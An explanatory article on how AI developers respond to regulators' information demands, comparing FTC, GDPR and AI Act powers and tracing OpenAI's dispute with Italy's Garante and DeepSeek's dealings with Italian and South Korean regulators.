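# How AI developers respond to regulators' demands for information

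## What an information demand is and what a company can do with one

An information demand is a regulator's formal request for documents, written answers, data or testimony, backed by a penalty or a court order. It usually comes before the regulator has accused anyone of wrongdoing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has had powers to make such demands since 1914. Europe's national data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, have them too. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to use them on providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini).

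Some AI developers have answered these demands. Others have taken a product offline, left a country, moved their legal base, told the regulator that its law did not apply to them, or gone to court. What a regulator gains by asking depends a good deal on which response a company chooses, and that choice depends on the consequences of not answering.

### Why regulators ask before they act

A regulator can test a chatbot like anybody else, but it cannot see from outside what data went into training, which tests the company ran before release and how they came out, or how many users complained. The obvious source for that information is the company. In 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand. According to the law firm Benesch, in *New FTC Investigation Into OpenAI May Shed Light on Developing AI Enforcement* (2023), the agency asked for detailed descriptions of complaints that OpenAI's products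 had made false or harmful statements about people, and for records of a security incident that had leaked user data.

The classic American statement of this point is *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950), in which the U.S. Supreme Court described the FTC's power as one "to get information from those who best can give it", who also have the most interest in withholding it. The Court compared the agency to a grand jury, which, unlike a judge, doesn't have to wait for someone to bring it a dispute. A grand jury can investigate on mere suspicion, or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. An agency that needed evidence of a violation before it could demand information would seldom be able to start an investigation.

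The FTC has another legal reason to demand information. It may bring an enforcement action only when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law (FTC, 2025), and it often forms that belief from the answers to a demand.

### Four powers compared

The FTC can demand information from AI developers in two main ways. It issues a civil investigative demand (CID), a type of subpoena, when it investigates a possible violation. A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, requires a company to file a special report, and the FTC can use it for broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC must use a CID when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. In Europe, data protection authorities rely on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, while the Commission sends requests for information (RFIs)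 under Article 91 of the AI Act.

| Power | Who may issue it | Usual deadline | Penalty for silence | Penalty for false answers | Route of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | The Commission or a single commissioner, under a Commission resolution | A "reasonable period" that the demand itself sets; staff can extend it | No automatic fine; contempt of court if the company defies a judge's order | Criminal prosecution, since answers are under oath | Petition to the FTC within 20 days, then defence in a federal court |
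| FTC 6(b) order | The Commission | Set in the order | $698 a day, from 30 days after a notice of default | Fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three years in prison, or both | Same as for a CID |
| GDPR, Article 58 | A national data protection authority | Set by the authority | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | No separate fine in the GDPR; national law may add an offence | National courts |
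| AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | The European Commission | Set in the request; extendable if the provider gives reasons in time | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Same fine as for silence | Reply to preliminary findings, then the EU Court of Justice |

None of the four sets a fixed number of days, so the deadline is nearly always negotiable. The penalties differ far more. *Offenses and penalties*, the section of the U.S. Code on FTC sanctions, makes a company that ignores a 6(b) order forfeit $100 a day. Inflation adjustments have raised that to $698, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A full year of default would cost about $255,000, which is little to a large AI developer, and the government has to sue to collect it. At that rate, a company would have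 to ignore the order for more than half a century to owe as much as the Commission can impose at once under the lower of its two ceilings.

American law treats lying much more harshly than silence. A company that does not answer a CID owes no penalty until a judge steps in, whereas an executive who swears to a false answer risks prosecution straight away. An old criminal provision also punishes wilfully refusing to let the FTC inspect and copy documents with up to three years in prison, but that too requires a conviction. The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, sets the same fine for failing to comply with a request and for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, whether the provider acted on purpose or through negligence.

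The GDPR power is the broadest on paper. An authority may order a company to provide "any information it requires for the performance of its tasks" (GDPR.eu, *Art. 58 GDPR Powers*). It may also audit the company and obtain access to personal data and premises. privacy-regulation.eu's annotated *Article 58 EU GDPR "Powers"* links these powers to Article 83(5), the higher of the regulation's two tiers of fines.

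Article 91 of the AI Act is narrower and more formal. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the documentation that providers must already keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a bad answer. Outside lawyers may reply on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. The law firm Orrick notes in *The EU AI Act* that the Commission's powers over these models do not allow it to directly interview staff or inspect offices, which it can do under the EU's Digital Services Act. It therefore relies heavily on written answers, although it can also demand access to the model itself.

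The Commission can impose a fine under Article 101 without a judge's prior approval. It sends the provider its preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a response, and then decides. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Neither article contains an equivalent of the American petition to cancel a demand, but a provider might still try to challenge the request in court, as Orrick reports that a large social media company did in a competition investigation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's procedural rules, the Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a ceiling of normally ten years.

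According to the European Commission, its AI Office, which supervises these providers, prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

### Why a civil investigative demand does not enforce itself

The FTC calls a civil investigative demand (CID) legally enforceable, but the agency cannot itself punish a company that ignores one. It must go through several steps and then persuade a judge to enforce the demand.

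Under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–1* of the U.S. Code, the FTC starts the process by delivering or mailing the demand to the company. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may have broken. The FTC can also serve a demand on a company abroad. The federal court in Washington, D.C. then handles any dispute, to the extent that American courts can claim authority over the company.

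Then the two sides negotiate. The FTC's procedural rules, *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, require the recipient to meet FTC staff within 14 days and to bring people who know how the company stores its records. Senior staff can narrow the questions and move the dates. Most of the argument about scope seems to happen in these negotiations. The FTC wrote in a blog post for businesses that it routinely works with recipients to narrow or defer requests.

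If talks fail, the company can file a petition to quash, a formal request that the FTC cancel or narrow the demand. It must file within 20 days of service, or by the demand's own deadline if that is sooner. The petition may run to 5,000 words and must contain every objection, and the FTC will normally consider only points that the company already raised with staff. Filing suspends the deadline for the disputed questions, but the company still has to answer the rest. The commissioners rule within 40 days. Since the FTC is reviewing its own demand, a company should not expect to win much at this stage. It files partly to preserve its objections, because a company that skips the petition may lose the right to raise them before a judge, according to *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections* in the National Law Review. The article cites the case of Tracers Information Specialists,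 a company under investigation for its dealings in personal data.

The FTC can go to court only after this, when its General Counsel asks a federal district court for an order enforcing the demand. If the judge grants it, the company can appeal. Disobeying the final order is contempt of court, and this is the first point at which simply not responding becomes dangerous. A company that uses every step can spend around three months before a judge sees the papers, and the lawsuit then takes more time. In the Tracers case, the FTC sued in February 2016 and the court enforced the demand in June.

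Resistance of this kind mostly delays compliance. In its post, the FTC counted 12 such lawsuits over three years. In all 11 that had ended, either the court enforced the demand or the recipient complied and settled. The FTC wrote the post to discourage resistance, so it had good reason to publicize that record, and the count covers only disputes that the agency chose to take to court. Most of the recipients were small firms. A developer with a large legal department may do better in negotiation, where nobody tracks the outcomes.

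### The Morton Salt test

The FTC wins these suits so regularly because of the standard judges apply. In 1947 the agency ordered a group of salt producers, already under a court decree about their pricing, to file detailed new reports on how they were obeying it. Several complied, but Morton Salt and International Salt refused because they doubted the FTC's power to demand the reports. They called the order a fishing expedition, since the agency had no evidence that they had broken the decree.

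The U.S. Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that it was one, and ruled against them anyway. An agency's demand is lawful, the Court held, if

1. the inquiry is within the agency's authority,
2. the demand is not too indefinite, and
3. the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

The agency does not need evidence of a violation, or even a firm suspicion of one. A court could uphold a demand that sprang from "official curiosity". The order in that case was for special reports under section 6, but courts treat other FTC demands much the same way. In a comment to another agency about CIDs, FTC staff quoted a 1977 appeals court decision that called the judge's role "strictly limited". They said a court must enforce a demand for reasonably relevant information unless producing it would be unduly burdensome. They concluded that an agency has to restrain itself because the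 courts are so deferential.

An investigation can exceed the agency's power if it is too sweeping and too far from its proper subject. One of the salt companies had warned that the FTC would next make car manufacturers file automobiles, and the Court was confident that the law would stop the agency long before that. The FTC also has no general authority over banks or common carriers. A company may also argue that a demand is retaliation for its speech. But a company that objects to the burden of a demand must provide evidence and raise the objection with the agency first. Morton Salt and International Salt had never asked the FTC to narrow the order, so the Court declined to consider whether it required too much.

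They lost, but nearly two and a half years passed between the FTC's order and the ruling. That delay may not matter much to a salt company, but an AI developer can release several generations of models in that time. By then, the answers may describe a product that nobody uses.

### The possible responses

A company that receives a demand can do one or more of the following. For instance, it can pause a product in one country while its lawyers answer the questions and prepare an appeal.

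- Full compliance: the company hands over everything, on time. The regulator learns the most this way, and the company may be supplying the evidence for a case against itself.
- Negotiated or partial compliance: the company agrees a narrower scope or a later date with the regulator, or holds some material back. In FTC investigations it must list each document it withholds as legally privileged and explain why.
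- Changing the product before answering: the company fixes the feature in question, so that its reply describes the repaired version. The regulator gets a change without having to order one, though any past violation remains.
- Pausing or leaving: the company switches the service off, or uses geoblocking, which means refusing service to users who connect from a given country. This can end the harm there quickly. It does not settle what the company owes for earlier conduct.
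- Moving the legal base: under the GDPR one national authority leads on a company's case, and the company's main establishment, the EU office where it takes its decisions on personal data, fixes which authority that is. Opening such an office can therefore shift future oversight to another country.
- Denying jurisdiction: the company replies that the regulator's law does not apply to it, perhaps because it has no office or customers in the country. The argument may be wrong in law and still work, if the regulator cannot reach any of the company's money or staff.
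- Litigation: the company petitions to quash, appeals against an order or a fine, or sues to block the demand. Some of these fights end in a judgment and others in an undertaking, a binding promise to a court or regulator, often in exchange for ending the case.

### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Most demands stay confidential. According to its overview, the FTC ordinarily does not disclose that an investigation exists, though it may confirm one if the target has already announced it or if the commissioners decide that disclosure serves the public interest. An FTC employee who publishes information from a file without permission commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 or a year in prison. Once the European Commission has opened formal proceedings against a model provider, it must protect the business secrets in the documents it has gathered.

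A formal objection ends this secrecy, because the FTC publishes petitions to quash and its rulings on them, except for confidential passages. An archived FTC list also shows the petitions by company name. A company that formally disputes a demand therefore reveals to its customers and investors that it is under investigation. If it wants to keep this from them, it has a good reason to resolve its differences with FTC staff in private.

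Outsiders can therefore study mostly cases in which somebody objected, sued or leaked, or in which the regulator announced its inquiry. When a developer answers a demand and hears nothing more, there is little or no public record of it. The FTC's remark that recipients generally cooperate suggests that such cases are common, but nobody outside the agencies can tell what share of demands AI developers answer in full. The public cases are good evidence of what happens after a particular response, but they probably exaggerate, perhaps by a lot, how often companies fight demands.

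## OpenAI and Italy: withdrawal, return, a move to Ireland and a court fight

The dispute between OpenAI and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, lasted three years. It is unusually well documented, because outsiders can read both the Garante's decision and the court judgment that struck it down. During the dispute, OpenAI blocked users in Italy, changed ChatGPT, answered two rounds of questions, moved its European base to Ireland and went to court. The Garante got changes to the product within a month, but the court overturned its €15 million fine.

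### The order of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali learned of the leak from the press and opened an inquiry, according to its final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

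On 30 March, the Garante's president issued an urgent order that barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Beyond the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data and had no evident legal basis for training its models on that data. It also objected that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages, although it required them to be at least 13. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported the next day that the ban would last until OpenAI complied with privacy law.

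The order gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply and to supply anything that might justify the alleged infringements, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI geoblocked Italy and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate. The company had little alternative, since it could not run a chatbot in Italy without processing what Italians typed into it. The block kept new Italian conversations out of OpenAI's systems but did nothing about Italians' data in the web pages on which OpenAI had already trained its models.

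OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, its executives spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and the company asked for the ban to end in letters over the next two days. On 11 April the board agreed to suspend the ban on nine conditions, listed in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April and report on each one, and the Garante warned that failing to report could itself lead to a fine. On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met all seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine against OpenAI* gives the same date for the Garante's announcement.

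### What OpenAI changed and what it held on to

The company reported these changes to the Garante over the course of 2023:

- Privacy notice: OpenAI published an explanation of how it uses personal data for training and linked to it from the home page, the log-in page and the sign-up page.
- Objections: it created an online form with which people in Europe could object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion. Until then, people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out of training.
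- Conversations: it gave users easier access to a form for keeping their chats out of training. An earlier version had existed since February 2023.
- Legal basis: it named "legitimate interest" as its ground for training. This ground allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned.
- Age: new users had to enter a date of birth. OpenAI turned away those under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed. Later in the year it hired Yoti, an age-checking company, to verify the ages of users in Italy from a selfie, an identity document or a credit card.

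Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, credits the Garante's ban with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. That seems right for the age checks and the opt-out for non-users, but is less clear for the other changes. OpenAI had started to document its legal basis in January 2023 and had revised its privacy notice on 14 March, before the leak. The ban probably sped up some work already under way.

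OpenAI also limited its concessions. The Garante had let it choose between consent and legitimate interest, and it chose legitimate interest, which did not require asking people for permission. It refused to promise that it would keep personal data out of training, arguing that models need such data to learn how language works. If ChatGPT produced false information about a person, OpenAI would try to correct the model, and if that failed, it would stop the chatbot from giving out information about that person. OpenAI maintained that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification, and that its age checks were therefore voluntary.

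The worst quarrel was over publicity. One condition required OpenAI to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. On that day, OpenAI reported that *La Repubblica* had published an interview with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that the company had bought space in two newspapers and put up a web page. It also proposed a joint video. OpenAI had not consulted the Garante, which expressed its "strong opposition" three days later. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, but the Garante replied in June that the plans fell below its expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

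### Two rounds of questions

The Garante sent OpenAI a request for information on 4 April 2023, covering how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about their data, how it kept out young children, and the March leak. It sent a second request on 6 October. OpenAI took 45 days to answer each one.

The Garante learned that more than 99% of the data in the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large open archive of web text. The rest came from licensed datasets or from OpenAI itself. The regulator also learned that the leak had affected 440 people in Italy. OpenAI described the filters it used to reduce personal data at each stage of training, although some of those details do not appear in the published decision.

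The most damaging information OpenAI supplied was the date on which it first drafted two documents. The first draft of its data protection impact assessment, which sets out a project's privacy risks, was dated 24 February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. Its assessment of legitimate interest was undated. The Garante asked about this at a hearing in April 2024, and OpenAI confirmed afterwards that the first draft of that document was also from 24 February 2023. OpenAI therefore could not show a written legal basis for training that predated the launch.

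OpenAI itself supplied the proof of this, which an outsider could hardly have found. But withholding the documents would not have helped it much, because the GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A company with no dated document to show risks being found in breach whether or not it answers. In the United States, the FTC has to prove its case when it investigates a deceptive practice.

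### The fine and OpenAI's defence

The Garante formally accused OpenAI of violations on 26 January 2024. The company replied in writing in March and at the hearing in April. The Garante decided the case on 2 November and announced its decision on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new information campaign, this time lasting six months. The Rome judgment, published by the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), lists five violations.

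- Failure to report the leak: a company must normally notify the competent authority within 72 hours. OpenAI told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in time but never told the Garante. It replied that it was about to open an Irish subsidiary and had assumed in good faith that the DPC would pass the information on.
- No proven legal basis: OpenAI could not show that it had identified one before it began processing. It replied that ChatGPT had started as a free research preview, and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in Europe had discovered the chatbot and used it as a service. The Garante answered that the law had applied from the day OpenAI put the service online for them.
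- Poor information: the Garante complained that in March 2023 the privacy notice existed only in English and told non-users nothing about training. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 articles, papers and notices that it had published since 2016.
- No age verification: before the ban, anyone could sign up without a check. OpenAI replied that it did not aim ChatGPT at children and had other safeguards against harmful output.
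- The failed campaign: OpenAI called this a misunderstanding. It said that it had no marketing department at the time and had organised what it could in about five weeks.

Two of the January accusations are missing from this list. One concerned false statements about people. The Garante may have left that one to Ireland, because it sent the DPC its files on infringements it considered still in progress. The other concerned a GDPR article on children's consent. OpenAI had argued that the article did not apply to processing that relied on other legal grounds, and its answers may have persuaded the Garante.

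OpenAI also told the Garante that its Italian revenue was small and had begun only with the paid version in February 2023, and that the alleged violations had earned it nothing. The Garante redacted the revenue figure for January to March 2023 from the published decision, so readers cannot use the decision to compare the fine with OpenAI's earnings in Italy. In his Cross-Border Data Forum article, Christakis compares the fine with the €20 million that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had to pay over mass biometric surveillance. He doubts whether OpenAI's fine was proportionate but considers the underlying findings hard to contest.

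### How an Irish office changes the regulator

Under the GDPR, each national authority is normally responsible for its own territory. In 2023, OpenAI had users throughout the EU but no office there, so any member state's authority could investigate it, and several did. Once a company has its main or only establishment in an EU country, that country's authority leads on cases that affect people in more than one country, in cooperation with the other authorities concerned, under an arrangement known as the one-stop-shop.

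The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in a July 2019 opinion that an establishment must be a real operation with a lasting purpose, so registering a company is not enough. OpenAI registered its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the subsidiary did not take over until 15 February 2024. That day it became the company that contracts with users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland, and it became responsible for their data. The DPC formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment the same day.

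OpenAI reported the March 2023 leak to the DPC on 23 March, one day before its Irish subsidiary existed. In the Garante's view, OpenAI should have notified the authority in every EU country with affected users, including Italy. If the same leak had happened on 20 March 2024, OpenAI would have had to notify only the DPC, which would also have led any investigation. The Garante would have taken part as one of the authorities concerned.

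It is harder to say who should decide when the conduct ended before the move but the inquiry did not. The Garante and the Rome court gave different answers:

| Conduct | Final decision | Who decides, according to the Garante | Who decides, according to the Rome court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak on 20 March 2023 | Before 15 February 2024 | Garante | Garante |
| Leak on 20 March 2023 | 2 November 2024 | Garante | Irish DPC |
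| A practice that began before the move and continued after it | After the move | Irish DPC | Irish DPC |
| Imagined leak on 20 March 2024 | After the move | Irish DPC | Irish DPC |

The whole €15 million fine depended on the second row. The Garante kept jurisdiction over the violations in its decision because it treated them as having ended before 15 February 2024. Italy never ruled on whether legitimate interest is a sufficient basis for training, arguably the most important question in the case for other AI developers. The Garante left that question to the DPC because the practice was still going on.

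### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. Its appeal automatically suspended the order for a new campaign. In March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI supplied a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million. OpenAI did so that May. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma annulled the entire decision and released the guarantee, so OpenAI seems never to have paid any of the fine. Each side paid its own legal costs because the questions were new.

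The court accepted OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante was the wrong authority, so it did not consider the other nine. The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company opens its first EU office in the middle of a case, so the court relied on the Board's 2019 opinion, which is not binding but carries weight as guidance. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the authority of the country where the company has set up, unless an authority has already taken its final decision. The court held that the Garante had been entitled to start its case in January 2024 but should have handed it to Ireland in February.

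The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing infringements. It relied on a passage describing the Board's questions as "mainly" concerning infringements of that kind. The court disagreed because "mainly" does not mean "only". It also reasoned that if jurisdiction depended on whether each infringement had ended, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority could act, and several authorities could end up with parts of the same case. The court added that authorities in other countries had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

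The judgment therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law in 2022 and 2023. In its client news item on the result, *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini accurately wrote that the Garante had "alleged" GDPR issues, since no court has confirmed or rejected them.

It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed. The day after the ruling, it said it could not assess an appeal without the court's reasons, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reported that the reasons became available on 28 May.

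### Choosing a regulator

That report's headline reflects a common suspicion that AI companies settle in Ireland to choose the authority that will supervise them. The dates in OpenAI's case are mixed evidence for this. The move took effect 20 days after the Garante formally accused the company, so the timing looks suspicious. But OpenAI had registered the Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, and it told the Garante that it had been working on the office before the leak. So it probably did not go to Ireland to escape the Italian case, although it may well have considered which regulator it would get there. The court did not examine motives, and its reasoning did not depend on them.

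There is a good case for a single lead authority. OpenAI told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had to answer questions from many data protection authorities in a very short time. Without a lead authority, a company could face a separate inquiry in each country over the same product, and perhaps contradictory orders about how to train the same model. EU lawmakers created the one-stop-shop to prevent this, and they gave the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment. A company that opens a genuine office in Dublin and answers to the DPC from then on is using the system as intended. The DPC is also not necessarily lenient, as it took the social media company X to court over AI training in 2024.

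The argument is much weaker for conduct that was over before the office opened. Christakis and Monga point out in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the Rome court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it up. A lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT, so they doubt that the DPC could punish what happened then. If they are right, a company that moves has no regulator for its earlier conduct. They warn that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately, could make all those cases collapse by opening an EU office a month before the first fine.

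That example may be a little too simple, since the office has to be genuine and OpenAI's took almost eleven months to go from registration to recognition. But the problem seems real, because on the Rome court's reading, a company under investigation gains from setting up in the EU at any point before the final decision. Slow authorities are the most exposed to this. The Garante took more than nine months to go from its accusations to its fine. It would have had to decide within three weeks to finish before OpenAI's move, and no authority could give a company a fair hearing in that time.

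The DPC could settle much of this by ruling on the launch period. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, no European authority other than the Garante had published a final decision on that period by March 2026. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU Court of Justice may have to decide whether a lead authority's power extends back to the launch period.

Relocation gives a company only partial protection. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma noted that even where another country's authority leads, a national authority can take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people. The Garante could in principle order another temporary halt like the one of March 2023, which got it far more from OpenAI than the fine did. It also keeps its full powers over companies with no EU establishment. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI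 €158,000, about a hundredth of OpenAI's fine, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. Among other failings, the Garante found that the company had been late in naming an EU representative, the contact person through whom a company with no EU office deals with each national authority.

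## DeepSeek: denying that European law applies

The Chinese developer DeepSeek took its app out of Italy's app stores in January 2025 and told the Garante that European privacy law did not apply to it. The Garante banned the service, and the ban was still in force a year later. OpenAI, by contrast, had withdrawn from Italy in 2023 and negotiated its return within a month. In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected local privacy law, answered the regulator's questions and returned to the app stores after about ten weeks.

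### Three days in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, in January 2025. Within days its chatbot was at the top of Apple's American app store. On 28 January the Garante sent a request for information to the two companies that run the service, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence. According to the Garante's *IA* (2025), a press notice from that day, they had 20 days to explain:

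- which personal data they collected, from which sources and for what purposes
- their legal basis for using the data
- whether they stored it on servers in China
- what information they used to train their models
- how they informed people, including those without an account, if they collected personal data from the web

The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to how they handled personal data.

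*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante's blocking order, records that when the Garante checked on 30 January, the app had indeed gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked. A message on the site warned that registration might be slow because of "large-scale malicious attacks" and that existing users could log in as normal. The Garante concluded that the companies were unquestionably serving people in Italy. It barred them from processing those people's data, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation. *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante's notice announcing the block, described the companies' reply as "entirely unsatisfactory".

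DeepSeek still had more than two weeks to answer, but it had already rejected the basis for the questions, so the Garante had little reason to wait. The regulator also treated the reply as an infringement, because Article 31 of the GDPR obliges companies to cooperate with authorities on request. The Garante had learned almost nothing from the companies about their training data. Its finding that DeepSeek stored data in China came from the privacy policy published on the company's website.

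### When the GDPR reaches a company with no EU office

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay, or if it monitors their behaviour there. The Garante relied on the first condition.

According to the GDPR's preamble, a company counts as offering a service to people in the EU only if there are signs that it means to serve them, such as letting them order in a local language or currency, or mentioning customers in the EU. It is not enough that they can open its website. DeepSeek could therefore have argued that Italians had simply found a website meant for the whole world.

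The app makes that argument very hard to sustain. Developers choose the countries in which Apple and Google list their apps, and DeepSeek's was available in Italy until the company removed it. Removing it did not undo the earlier data collection, and DeepSeek kept serving Italians who already had accounts. The Garante explained its reasoning on this point only briefly and did not go through the signs listed in the preamble. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) gave fuller reasons in a press release that June, noting that the app had a German description in the stores and that people could use it in German. Christakis and Raj (2026) report in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that every data protection authority that considered DeepSeek's argument rejected it.

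DeepSeek's later actions also fit badly with its claim. On 14 February 2025 it published a privacy policy with a section for European users, which named a legal basis for each use of their data. On 28 May it told Greece's data protection authority that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna, as its EU representative. A company needs one only if Article 3(2) applies to it. The Greek authority had ordered the appointment a week earlier, and it closed that part of its investigation the day after DeepSeek's notice. The appointment did not give DeepSeek a lead authority, so each country can still pursue its own case.

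### What the Italian block could reach

The Garante addressed its order to two companies in China and did not order internet providers to block the website. If DeepSeek disobeyed, it risked a fine in the GDPR's higher tier and a criminal penalty under Italian law, but it had no EU office from which Italy could easily collect a fine.

The order also could not stop people in Italy from using DeepSeek's models. The company publishes their weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computer or offer it to others as a service. A copy that runs on an Italian company's own machines doesn't need to send conversations to DeepSeek, and the order covers only what DeepSeek does with Italians' data. Running a local copy largely removes the risk that conversations end up in China. It doesn't help people whose personal data DeepSeek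 may have used in training, since nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to a US government evaluation that Christakis and Raj cite. They conclude that regulators had no discernible effect on the company's worldwide growth. That may be right, but the figure can't show whether the ban worked in Italy, because it is global and counts downloads, not people. Microsoft researchers estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but a small share in Europe and North America. Regulation may have contributed to this gap, but DeepSeek would probably have done much better in those three countries anyway, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there.

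Some institutions have tried to stop people from running the weights by controlling their own equipment. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, following requirements from the US Department of Energy, banned DeepSeek's products, including downloadable models, from devices that the department owned. A data protection authority has no comparable control over a whole country's computers. It may also be unclear who is using the models. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, October 2026) reported that regulators feared companies were unwittingly relying on Chinese AI through open-source software that uses it.

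### How DeepSeek answered South Korea

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025. At the end of the month, the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent questions to the company's headquarters in China. It also sought cooperation through diplomatic channels, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*. DeepSeek had no representative in the country at the time but named one within weeks. It also acknowledged that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched worldwide.

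On 15 February, at the PIPC's request, DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the PIPC thought this was the first time the company had suspended its service voluntarily. But two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had told the Garante that it had removed the Italian app itself. In both countries, new users could not get the app from their country's stores, while people with accounts could carry on and the website stayed open. DeepSeek went on answering the regulator's questions in Korea, but not in Italy.

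The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. It was the first regulator to release the results of an investigation into DeepSeek, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, received the full text of what users typed and information about their devices and networks.

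DeepSeek replied that it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience, and that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance. The PIPC answered that neither purpose required sending whole prompts. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the PIPC estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. That number is probably too high. The service had about 50,000 users a day for a month, and multiplying 50,000 by 30 days gives 1.5 million, but this would count someone who used it every day 30 times.

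DeepSeek made several changes during the inquiry:

- On 17 March it gave users a way to keep their prompts out of training.
- On 28 March it submitted a new privacy policy with the details that Korean law requires. It also removed a passage about recording users' typing patterns, which it said it had never actually done.
- On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano.
- It added an age check, having previously banned children under 14 without checking anyone's age.

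The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek also delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano and establish a legal basis for sending data abroad. Such a recommendation gains the force of a binding order if the company accepts it within ten days, and the company must then report on its progress within 60 days. According to Asia Business Daily, a PIPC official said that DeepSeek could decide when to resume downloads once it had accepted and carried out the recommendations. DeepSeek resumed downloads on 28 April.

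How fully DeepSeek complied is less certain. Christakis and Raj write that it accepted the recommendations, whereas Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The PIPC planned at least two follow-up reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025, but that entry is based on a competition for good administrative practice, which is weak evidence that DeepSeek had done everything it promised.

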